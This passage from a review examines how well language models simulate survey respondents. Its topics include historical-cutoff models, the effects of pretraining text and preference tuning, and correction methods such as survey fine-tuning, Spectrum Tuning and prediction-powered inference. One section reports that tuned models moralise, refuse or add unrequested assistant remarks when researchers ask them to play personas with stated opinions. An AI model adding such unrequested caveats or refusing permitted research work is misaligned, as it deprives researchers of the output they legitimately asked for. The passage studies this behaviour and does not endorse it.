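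To make a prediction, the system joins the three lists into one list of 150 numbers, $x_0$, and passes it through three layers of the form

$$x_{l+1} = x_0 \odot (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the lists number by number, and training sets $W_l$ and $b_l$. The multiplication lets the three parts affect each other, so that a respondent's outlook can count for a lot on one question and little on another, or matter more in some years. Further layers turn the result into the probability that the person agrees. Kim and Lee average these probabilities over all respondents in a year, with weights that make the sample match the population and a correction for a bias that the averaging introduces.

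They tested the system on three kinds of hidden answers: scattered individual answers, all the answers to a question in one year, and all the answers to a question in every year. AUC in the table is the chance that the system rates a randomly chosen person who agreed as more likely to agree than a randomly chosen person who disagreed, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Hidden answers | AUC for individuals | Public estimates within 5 points |
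|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| A whole year's answers to a question | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| A question's answers in every year | 0.701 | 17.5% |

The system predicts answers for hidden years well. The average error was 4.6 points when the hidden year came before all the years with known answers, which is the case most relevant to history. Removing whole groups of related questions reduced accuracy only slightly, so the system doesn't depend on finding a nearly identical question.

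However, the language model adds less than these figures suggest. Fitting a trend to a question's known percentages gave an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for the full system. A trend needs at least two years of data, so the comparison favours it by leaving out the hardest questions. But Kim and Lee's method has an advantage mainly on those questions. About 60% of the survey's questions appeared only once, and the system's average error was 5.1 points for questions with a single known year.

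### Same-sex marriage and school busing

Hiding known answers can't show how good the predictions are for years in which the General Social Survey really didn't ask the question. Kim and Lee therefore searched the Roper Center's archive, which holds polls from many organisations back to 1935, for questions that measured the same thing. In 624 cases where the General Social Survey had no answers for that year, their predictions differed from the other polls by 12.0 points on average. The General Social Survey's own results differed from matching polls by 11.2 points, because of differences in wording and sampling, so the predictions were almost as close to the other polls as real survey results were. This is a loose check, because a typical prediction error of 4 points would be enough to raise the difference from 11.2 to 12.0, if prediction errors are independent of the differences between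 surveys and both are roughly normal.

One gap is support for same-sex marriage, where the system had no answers from 1972 to 2005. Its estimates closely follow 16 other polls from 1992 to 2015, including the gradual rise in support, but there is no such check for the 1970s and 1980s. The estimates for those decades also describe how people would have answered a question that many of them had probably never considered, and its wording might have mattered more then than later. The system itself predicts slightly less support for a version of the question with the word "should".

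The model was also used to predict answers for years after the survey had dropped a question. Until 1996, the survey asked whether people favoured busing Black and white children to schools in other districts to integrate the schools. Gallup asked a similar question in 2019, and the model's prediction for that year was close to Gallup's result. This is encouraging, but it is a comparison with only one poll.

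The results are much weaker for questions the survey never asked. About two thirds of the estimates were off by more than 10 points, which is too inaccurate for most purposes. Across all three tasks, predictions were also less accurate for racial minorities and for people with less education or income. Historical archives contain little by many of these groups, but the predictions here were less accurate even though the survey had interviewed them.

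Researchers can sometimes check a model's answers to questions that nobody could have asked when its training texts were written. In *In Silico Sociology*, Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) used a model trained on texts published through 2019 to simulate how American liberals and conservatives would answer questions about COVID-19. Pollsters had surveyed Americans during the pandemic, so the researchers could compare the simulated divisions with real ones. This check is impossible for new questions put to simulated people of 1850, because nobody can survey the real ones.

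### Why the method doesn't reach 1850

Kim and Lee shuffled each part of the system's information to see how much it mattered. Shuffling the questions lowered the AUC for hidden years from 0.857 to 0.509, about chance. Shuffling the respondents lowered it to 0.720, and shuffling the years lowered it only to 0.849. The system therefore seems to learn little from the date itself. It can estimate support for same-sex marriage in 1985 mainly because people surveyed in 1985 answered other questions about religion, sex and politics, and later surveys show how those answers correlate with support for same-sex marriage.

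All these predictions are for years in which the survey interviewed people about something, and they remained accurate when the nearest known answer to a question was eight or more years away. The method could not reach back to 1850, because there are no respondents from that year and training would have no data from which to set the numbers that represent them or the year. One could extend the method to other polls from the 1930s onwards if individual respondents' answers survive. For earlier periods, a researcher could only extend a trend backwards or return to texts.

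### Talking to 1930

Researchers can also study how living people react to a historical model. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in the United States and Britain talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. One task was to guess how the model would complete a sentence about a married woman taking a job when her husband could support the household. Participants had up to three attempts to guess both the verdict and the reason.

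The experiment measured the "illusion of moral decline", the tendency to believe that people used to be more moral. Before and after the session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. In the Talkie group, the rating for today minus the rating for the past went from −0.80 to 0.07. In the GPT-5.5 group it hardly changed, from −0.61 to −0.54. The change was 0.79 points larger with Talkie (d = 0.56), and almost all of it came from lower ratings of people a hundred years ago.

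Yakura and colleagues state that a conversation with Talkie doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed. It also doesn't show that Talkie's lack of later knowledge caused the effect, since Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in style and ability too, and participants knew they were talking to a model of the past. They gave their second ratings minutes after the conversation, so the effect may not last.

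It isn't clear that the participants' new view of the past was more accurate, either. Many asked Talkie about race, women's rights and homosexuality, topics on which they expected its views to shock them, and then lowered their ratings of how much people had valued kindness and honesty. A person can hold prejudiced views and still value kindness, at least towards some people. The experiment does support Polay and colleagues' worry that casual users will take Talkie's answers for what people in general believed. Sessions with a median length of 22 minutes were enough to change what participants thought of a whole generation.

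### The missing test against early polls

The obvious way to test Varnum and colleagues' proposal is to put early Gallup questions to a historical model and compare its answers with the published percentages. No published study appears to have done this systematically. The closest is a small check in an appendix to *Time Machine Experiments*. Eight of the experiment's twelve sentences came from Gallup questions first asked between 1936 and 1969. Talkie's usual answer was on the same side as the public's for five of the eight, or five of seven if we exclude a question on abortion that was not strictly comparable.

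A coin toss would get at least five of eight right 36% of the time, so that score is almost no evidence either way. Agreeing on the side is also a low standard, because opinion can shift a lot while the most common answer stays the same. In Saha and colleagues' data, the share of Bangladeshis who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but this was still the most common answer. Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects, and they warn that the comparison doesn't test Talkie against opinion from its own era, because even the oldest poll is later than its cutoff.

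The Zurich team's models with cutoffs in 1939 and 1946 would allow a fairer test, since Gallup was already polling before both dates. Researchers would have to remove reports of the polls from the training text, because newspapers printed them. They could then compare the model's percentages with Gallup's on many questions, and check whether the model did better than a guess such as an even split. A good result would be the first real evidence that print can be used to estimate the opinions of people nobody surveyed. It would apply most directly to the 1930s and 1940s, when most American adults could read and newspapers were cheap, and less to earlier periods, when a much smaller share of the population wrote or read the texts that survive.

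## What do training texts and tuning each do to the answers?

A simulated answer can be wrong because the training texts gave the model a distorted picture of a population, or because tuning changed the answer it would otherwise have given. Researchers can't tell which from one finished chatbot, so they need pairs of models that differ in just one respect, such as Talkie-1930 and its web-trained twin. A base model and its tuned version share their pretraining, so a difference between their answers must come from tuning or from how researchers question them, which has a large effect on the answers.

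### Which opinions the texts contain

Pretraining makes a view likely in proportion to how much text expresses it, not how many people hold it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political mix in four datasets used to pretrain three open models. They used language models to label a sample of English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the documents leaned either way, but left-leaning ones were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. The real imbalance may be larger, because the labelling models often marked left-leaning documents as neutral.

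The prominent topics also differed, with minority rights, affordable housing and renewable energy in left-leaning documents, and taxes, Christianity and gun laws in right-leaning ones. A model may therefore have fewer examples to draw on for conservative views about affordable housing than about gun laws.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the datasets' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' own, and found an average correlation of 0.88. The base version of one model, Olmo 3, already correlated with its pretraining data at 0.91 or more, so its political lean was mostly there before tuning. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that moral concepts emerge in pretraining and that tuning rearranges them.

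Eight issues are very few for a correlation, though. The four datasets were also so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model would probably correlate with any of them, not just its own. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) shows a clearer contrast across 32 Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. The models' positions strongly reflected their training texts but did not correlate strongly with public opinion in surveys.

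### Changing the text or the language

Changing the training text and seeing whether the answers change too gives more convincing evidence. As part of six studies in *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an open model extra pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media, and its answers about China's institutions and leaders became more favourable. Commercial models also answered such questions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of places with less media freedom. The comparison between countries is only a correlation, but the training experiment shows how it could arise.

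A government can influence a model more easily in a language with little text from other sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. A researcher who simulates Uyghurs in their own language may therefore get answers influenced considerably by state media.

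Changing only the language of the prompt also changes which training texts matter. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched OLMo-2-32B's training data for passages associated with its moral reasoning and found that different languages drew on different parts of the data. Some of this difference may reflect how the model phrased its reasoning rather than where it learned the values. A different answer also isn't necessarily the one local people would give. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) found that pretrained models expressed different values in different languages, but the differences did not match those between the cultures. Those models are long out of date, but newer tests of local-language prompts have also given inconsistent results.

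### Writing about a group and writing by it

Even plenty of text by a group's members may not help, because online text rarely identifies its author. A survey of blind people measures

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{the author is blind}),$$

while a model with a persona prompt estimates something closer to

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{the text mentions blindness}).$$

Simulated members of a group can sound like outsiders, which Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute to the training text. A blind woman who complains online about property taxes, for example, probably won't mention her eyesight, so a model can't connect her opinion with blindness, and sighted people write a lot of the text that does mention blindness.

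To test it, they collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them, then checked which set the models' answers resembled more. They used six measures of similarity and four models, for 24 comparisons per group. When the question was about life as a member of the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 23 for White people. White people seldom remark on their own race, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others, which may explain their result. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

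Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often moved the answers closer to those of real members of the group, as one would expect if the label were part of the problem. But all four models tested were tuned models from 2023, so the study can't show whether base models have the same problem.

### Why rewards narrow opinion

In preference training, developers reward a model for replies that raters like, and penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. Suppose they start from the base model. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability for answer $y$, $r(y)$ the reward for that answer, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

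$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard solution. Differentiating with respect to each $\pi(y)$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities add up to 1, gives

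$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0,$$

and therefore

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

So the best strategy is to multiply each answer's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale. Suppose the base model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The first answer's weight becomes $0.6 \times e^2 \approx 4.43$ and the second's stays at 0.4. Rescaling gives probabilities of about 92% and 8%.

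Raters can be much less one-sided than the tuned model's answers. Developers often derive rewards from raters' choices between pairs of replies using the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a reward difference of 1 means that raters prefer the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time. A preference of that size has turned a 60–40 split into near-unanimity, even though more than a quarter of raters' choices go against it. The raters were also judging which reply was better, not how many people would give it.

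A weaker penalty makes the effect far stronger. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the second answer's probability falls to about 3 in 100,000. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, at the exact optimum, no answer falls to zero probability if the base model gave it a nonzero one. But real training may not be able to reach that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when it can't, a small $\beta$ tends to push a model towards a single output.

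Under the formula, tuning can also widen the range of opinion. If the reward favours the 40% answer by just 0.2, and $\beta$ is still 0.5, the answers split almost evenly, which is a wider spread than before. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that whether the optimum is narrower than human opinion depends on the reward, the starting model and the humans in question.

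The same arithmetic could explain why some studies find simulated groups too similar and others find them too different. Suppose 60% of one party and 40% of another support a policy, and the base model reproduces those figures. If raters prefer replies that support the policy, whoever is being simulated, tuning shifts the figures to 92% and 83%. If raters prefer the reply that best fits the person described, tuning shifts them to 92% and 8%.

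### Base and tuned versions of the same model

Santurkar and colleagues (2023) observed early on that base models' answers are distributed more like the public's than tuned models' answers are, according to *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026). The tuned models of the time also leaned to the left of American demographic groups and represented people aged 65 and over poorly.

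A larger comparison shows that the effect depends on the question. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and gambles. A model scores 100 for predicting the exact percentage of people who chose each option, and 0 for doing no better than an even split between the options. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8.

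Hu and colleagues tested the base and tuned versions of 13 models. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided (r = −0.942), and tuning eventually made the predictions worse, which on a yes-or-no question would happen at a split of roughly 76 to 24. In a statistical breakdown of the overall effect, less varied output accounted for a loss of 1.74 points, and other factors, probably better instruction-following, accounted for a gain of 6.46.

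Tuning that concentrates answers would produce this pattern, but the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of tuning. Hu and colleagues measured base models' probabilities for the option letters but asked tuned models to state percentages. Base models may also have done well on divided questions partly by accident. The best of them scored only 15.9, so their predictions were often not much better than an even split, which is nearly right when people are evenly divided.

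Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided the first problem by giving both versions of three open models the same two tasks. In one, the model played individual Americans in an interview, and another model sorted its free-text replies into the survey's answer categories. In the other, it estimated the percentages directly. The 59 questions came from a 2019 Pew survey on the economy. The table shows the average error, measured as the percentage of answers one would have to change to match the real distribution:

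| Model | Playing people, base | Playing people, tuned | Estimating, base | Estimating, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

Tuning made the models much worse at playing people but made two of the three slightly better at estimating. Still, the base models barely beat an even split, which uses no information and would have an error of 27.1 on this measure. They did better on a measure that gives credit for near misses.

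Comparisons between groups such as Democrats, Republicans and Protestants give better evidence for the base models, which ranked the differences fairly well (correlations of 0.61 to 0.75) but shrank them to about 70% of their real size. The tuned versions ranked the differences less well and roughly doubled them. Tuned models also repeated themselves far more, even at a setting that makes word choice more random.

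Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model is an assistant playing a person, so everyone it plays has some of the assistant's traits. They acknowledge the simpler explanation that tuning reduces variety without creating any such character. Their best estimator was Claude Opus 4.6, with an error of 14.2, but they couldn't test how its base version plays people because companies don't release the base versions of their best models. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the same trade-off exists in those models.

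### Most of the variety can go before any rewards

A model can lose variety earlier in tuning, so the reward formula can't be the whole explanation. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 70B, at each stage of its development. Its developers first trained it to imitate example replies to instructions, then applied preference training, and finally rewarded it for answers that software can check. Ziaei gave it short descriptions of real people from 12 countries, including their values and religion, and had it predict their answers to six World Values Survey questions.

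| Stage | Correct answers | Spread, WEIRD countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After example replies | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After checkable rewards | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Training models to imitate example replies halved the spread of their answers overall, measured again as the ratio of simulated to real standard deviations. Preference training restored a little of it. One plausible reason for the drop is that the example replies are mostly in one helpful voice, so a model can learn a narrow range of answers by copying them.

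However, Ziaei recorded only each persona's most probable answer, so the test measures how much that answer changes from one persona to the next. In the 60–40 example, it would miss the narrowing that the formula describes, because the most probable answer is the same before and after preference training.

The base model's answers varied more than real people's, and its average error was larger than the tuned versions'. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, more often than the model at any stage of training. But the base model's overall distribution of answers was closer to the real one than that of any other model in the study, including several commercial ones. It may therefore suit a researcher who wants the range of opinion in a country, but not one who wants the best guess about a person.

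The gap between WEIRD countries and the rest appeared only after tuning. A shortage of training text about Nigeria or Ethiopia therefore can't by itself explain why simulated people there are so alike, though it may make tuning affect them more. Most other tuned models had a similar gap, but the small Qwen model in the study had almost none, so tuning doesn't always have this effect.

### Refusals and unpleasant opinions

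Developers deliberately use tuning to remove some kinds of answers, such as insults. This is sensible for a customer service assistant but a problem for anyone simulating a population that includes bigots. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, examined this problem using base and tuned versions of six open models. The team included several of the researchers who introduced silicon sampling.

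Their prompts described someone who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, for example a gay person who dislikes straight people, and had the model complete that person's opinion. Base models refused about 2% of the time and moralised about 1% of the time. Given the same text, tuned models moralised in about 40% of cases and made remarks as an AI assistant in two thirds. One praised the persona for appreciating Asian people and then warned against generalising about them. An instruction not to editorialise reduced such remarks but led to more refusals.

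Even with that instruction, tuned models gave an opinion consistent with the prompt only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for base models. A third of the prompts stated a dislike, and about a third of the base models' replies contained something negative about the group, but only 9% of the tuned models' replies did. A sociologist who used the tuned models to study prejudice would find much less of it than the prompts had specified.

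Tuned models were reluctant even on subjects that weren't sensitive. They were much less likely than base models to give an opinion of people whose favourite colour was, say, orange. But when Lyman and colleagues asked the same personas about cargo shorts, tuned models were slightly more likely to give an opinion. Tuned models also followed instructions better in a second task, where the models played 1,322 real survey participants and listed four words describing each American party. Most base models produced the four words and then kept writing.

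A writer's party was easier to tell from the tuned models' lists, and from human lists, than from the base models' lists, so tuning corrected a weakness of GPT-3. But human participants used more negative and extreme words about Republicans than about Democrats, and tuning largely removed this difference. That may be desirable in a chatbot, but it misrepresents how Americans talk about the parties.

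Newer results suggest that the reluctance extends to survey answers. Hu and colleagues found that even the best models often did worse than assuming an even split of answers on questionnaires measuring manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies. In Ziaei's study, GPT-4o answered "never justifiable" for every simulated person asked whether a man may beat his wife. Most real people give that answer, but Kenyans averaged 3.44 on the ten-point scale, and a charity working against domestic violence would want to know about the people the simulation left out.

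### Errors that match no social group

Boelaert and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias*, dispute the idea that a model's errors lean towards the views of the kind of person who wrote most of its training texts. They found that models' answers to each question were strongly biased and varied little, but that the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. A model might resemble one part of society on one question and a quite different part on another. They call this "machine bias" and contrast it with the more familiar views that models represent the population or speak for a particular social group.

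*Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), a French commentary on an early version of the study, quotes its finding that personal details such as class or age barely changed the answers, and not consistently in the right direction. If this is correct, a researcher can't fix a simulation by adding more personas from whichever group seems underrepresented. The Singaporean simulations described earlier, for example, were too liberal about immigration and divorce but too strict about benefit fraud.

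This is compatible with Ceron and colleagues' finding that their models leaned left on most issues, because a model can lean left on average and still make errors on particular questions that no social group shares. Tuning could also cause machine bias. Raters' preferences push the model towards whichever answer sounds best on each question, and those answers need not together match the outlook of any real kind of person. This would explain both the low variety and the changing direction, though nobody has shown that it is the cause.

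The format of the question is another possible cause. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) showed that models' answers to survey questions depend on the order of the options and the letters that label them. Suppose a model picks option A 60% of the time, whatever that option is. If A is "strongly agree" on one question and "never" on the next, the model will seem to have strong but unrelated opinions on the two questions. Randomising the order removes the effect of this preference, but the answers may then just split evenly between the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues pointed out that such a model will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided.

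Wording causes similar problems. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, 2025) found that some effects of changing a prompt resemble human response biases. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a study that found base models' answers so dependent on wording that surveys couldn't measure their political bias. This is a serious objection to comparing base and tuned models by survey, but it is weaker against Grief-Albert and colleagues, whose interviews had no options to reorder. A preference for certain answer letters also couldn't have made their base models rank the differences between groups correctly.

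### Do other prediction methods have the same problem?

Some compression would occur even with a perfect model. Let $Y$ be a person's answer and $X$ everything the prompt says about them. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the variance that the prompt can explain, and the second is the variance among people with the same description. Guessing the average answer for each description reproduces only the first term. If the descriptions explain a quarter of the variance in people's answers, these guesses have half the real standard deviation. Ziaei estimated that the best single guesses from the World Values Survey descriptions would have kept only about 0.31 of the real spread, less than the tuned models kept on average. To reproduce the full spread, a simulation has to draw answers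 at random from the right distribution for each description.

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested whether compression is specific to language models. They used a Mandarin-language survey of 1,206 people from after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Three open models predicted each person's answers to 14 questions from that person's demographic details, their answers to 28 other questions, and the percentages for the whole population. For comparison, Ku and colleagues trained a random forest, a conventional statistical method that combines many decision trees, on other participants' answers.

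They also tested a version of each language model from which they had removed the internal pattern of activity associated with refusing requests:

| Model | Correct answers | Spread | Correct, refusals removed | Spread, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 | 45.2% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 | 52.0% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 | 45.4% | 0.45 |
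| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 | – | – |

The random forest was the most accurate, but its predictions varied less than those of two of the three language models, so compressed spread is not unique to language models. The comparison may make language models look better than they usually are, because these models were given the real percentages and most silicon samples are generated without them.

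Removing refusals had no consistent effect. It slightly increased the spread for gpt-oss but reduced it for the other two models, most of all for Gemma. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, perhaps the most sensitive question in the survey, accuracy fell from 28.2% to 18.6% for gpt-oss but rose from 12.0% to 18.5% for Gemma. Ku and colleagues conclude that researchers should check the effect of safety training separately for each model.

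The experiment's method of removing refusals leaves most of the tuning in place, because the model has still learned from the same example replies and raters' preferences. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding that tuned models play people less well than base models do. It suggests that refusal training is not the main reason simulated people are too alike, and that switching to an "uncensored" chatbot is unlikely to restore the missing variety.

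## Can the distortions be corrected?

Researchers can improve simulated answers by training the model further on data with varied answers, changing how they ask the question, or correcting the model's averages with a small human survey. Disabling refusals doesn't restore the missing variety.

### Training on survey results

The most direct remedy is to train the model on real people's answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast et al., 2025) did this with 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, Pew's regular survey of Americans. Given a question and a description of a group, such as people who live in the South, the model computed a probability for each answer. Training moved these probabilities towards the group's real percentages by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over questions and groups. This divergence becomes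 very large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose, so the training directly counters the model's tendency to vary its answers less than real people do.

They tested the trained models on topics that the training questions hadn't covered, and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the earth mover's distance from the real answers for the largest model, Llama 3 70B:

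| | New topics | Different survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split between the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Before training, with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A second sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training reduced the error by about a third on new topics and by two fifths on the other survey. The remaining error was about three times that of a second human sample. More data would reduce it further, but slowly. A quarter of the training data produced about three quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues project that 25 times as much data would reduce the error of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, to 0.07.

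The improvement extended to groups that were missing from the training data. None of the training groups was defined by age, for example, but errors for age groups fell nearly as much as those for the trained groups. Llama 2 7B also began to respond to the description of each group. Before training, its predictions didn't reflect which education levels hold similar views, but afterwards they did, even for levels it hadn't been trained on.

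Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used much the same method on the World Values Survey. They trained seven models on 46 countries and tested them on other countries, including eight in Africa, and on new questions. Their score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a perfect match scores 1. For the tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the results were:

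| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 |

Answers were much harder to predict for a new question than for a new country, and training on the country made no difference for new questions. The method therefore seems better suited to estimating how Nigerians would answer a question already asked elsewhere than to predicting answers to a question nobody has asked. Synthetic polls of Americans have the same weakness.

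However, the good results for new countries don't show that the model had learned much about those countries. Cao and colleagues repeated the tests with a randomly chosen wrong country in each prompt. Training had raised the average score from 0.613 to 0.823, and it was still 0.786 with the wrong countries. More than four fifths of the improvement must have come from learning how people in general answer such questions. Some of the improvement may also have come from reversing the effects of earlier tuning, since the base version of the same model started at 0.765 and rose only to 0.812.

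The trained models still portrayed countries as too similar, and Cao and colleagues advise caution about using such simulations for now, whether or not the model has had special training. Both studies used models that are small or old by current standards, so the results don't show how much a leading model would gain.

### Training that restores variety

Survey questions are not the only tasks with many right answers. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 such tasks, including opinion questions, poems in a set format and random draws from a list of numbers. They used these tasks to train base models in place of the usual tuning.

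Each training example starts with a description of the task, followed by a series of answers in random order, often all from the same person. The model learns to predict the answers but not the description or the questions. It has only the description when predicting the first answer, so it does best by matching each answer's probability to how often that answer occurs. With each further answer, it can narrow its prediction to suit that person. The varied content of the training data seems to matter more than this format. When Sorensen and colleagues used the same format for tasks with a single right answer, the models matched human distributions less well than base models without this training.

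Researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven new datasets, most of them of human judgements. In 21 comparisons with the base models, the Spectrum-tuned models matched the real distribution better in ten, about equally well in ten and worse in one. Versions with ordinary tuning did worse than the base models in 20 of the 21. On questions from international opinion surveys, Gemma 3's divergence from the real distribution was 0.270 after ordinary tuning, 0.094 for the base model and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning.

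So most of the benefit comes from avoiding the damage that ordinary tuning does. The new training also made the models easier to use, raising the probability they put on valid answers from about half to more than 90%. It did little to improve predictions of individual people's answers. Given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma predicted the next one correctly 42.6% of the time after the new training, compared with 42.1% for the base model and 40.4% after ordinary tuning.

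Spectrum Tuning requires a base model, which companies don't release for their best systems. The models it produces are also generally worse than conventionally tuned ones at tasks with right answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best reply and reproducing a range of replies may conflict so fundamentally that they require separate models.

### Asking for words instead of numbers

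Researchers who can't retrain a model can still change how it answers. For example, describing the ends of a scale in words helped Wang's models. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) stopped asking for a number altogether. They work for Colgate-Palmolive, which makes personal care products, and PyMC Labs, a consultancy. Both companies have a commercial interest in replacing consumer surveys with something cheaper.

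In 57 surveys, 9,300 Americans saw an idea for a personal care product and rated how likely they were to buy it, from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played consumers with the same demographic traits. When asked for a rating, the models usually gave a 3 and almost never a 1 or a 5, whereas people mostly gave a 4 or a 5.

In the new method, the simulated consumer writes a short reaction instead. Another model turns the reaction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. If $s_r$ is the similarity between the reaction and the statement for rating $r$, the probability of that rating is

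$$p(r) = \frac{s_r - s_{\min}}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}(s_k - s_{\min})},$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the lowest of the five similarities. Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.45. Subtracting 0.30 and rescaling gives probabilities of 0, 10, 20, 40 and 30%. A mildly positive comment therefore counts as a mixture of ratings, mostly 4s and 5s, and the software doesn't have to choose one.

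This nearly eliminated the problem with the spread of answers. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, GPT-4o's similarity to the human ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.88. The method also ranked the products well, but the improvement there was much smaller. Direct ratings had already produced a correlation between simulated and real product averages that was about 80% of the highest value one could expect, and the new method raised this to 90%. Maier and colleagues estimated that highest value by repeatedly splitting the human participants in half and correlating the two halves. The correlation itself was below 0.90, because the products' real averages were all close to 4, which limits how well even two groups of people can agree on their order.

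A further test shows that a realistic distribution can be misleading. When Gemini received no demographic facts, the distribution of its ratings was even closer to the real one, with a similarity of 0.91, but its ranking of the products fell from 92% of the attainable correlation to 50%. It gave generally high ratings, as the real consumers did, but didn't distinguish well between products. Those ratings would have been less useful to a company choosing which toothpaste to develop.

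Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so they don't know how well the statements would work on others. When they asked Gemini how relevant the product was, the new method reached 82% of the attainable correlation, while having the model convert its own comment into a rating reached 91%. They think the method succeeded here because the training data contain many reviews and discussions of such products, and they expect it to fail on subjects that people have written little about. The surveys measured only what people said they would buy, and nobody compared the simulated ratings with sales, so the study doesn't show that the method can predict purchases.

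### Correcting an average with a human sample

Better training and better questions can reduce errors, but they don't reveal how large the error will be on the next question. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that good results in past tests aren't enough, because even small errors can bias a result if they are related to what the researcher is studying, such as a difference between two parties. They cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Researchers could trust the simulated answers if they knew the errors were unrelated to anything under study, but finding that out requires human data.

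A small human sample can correct such errors even if nobody understands their cause. The method, prediction-powered inference, applies an old idea from survey statistics to machine predictions. The researcher interviews $n$ people, has the model predict the answers of those same people, and also has it predict the answers of a much larger number $N$ from the same population. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the estimate as

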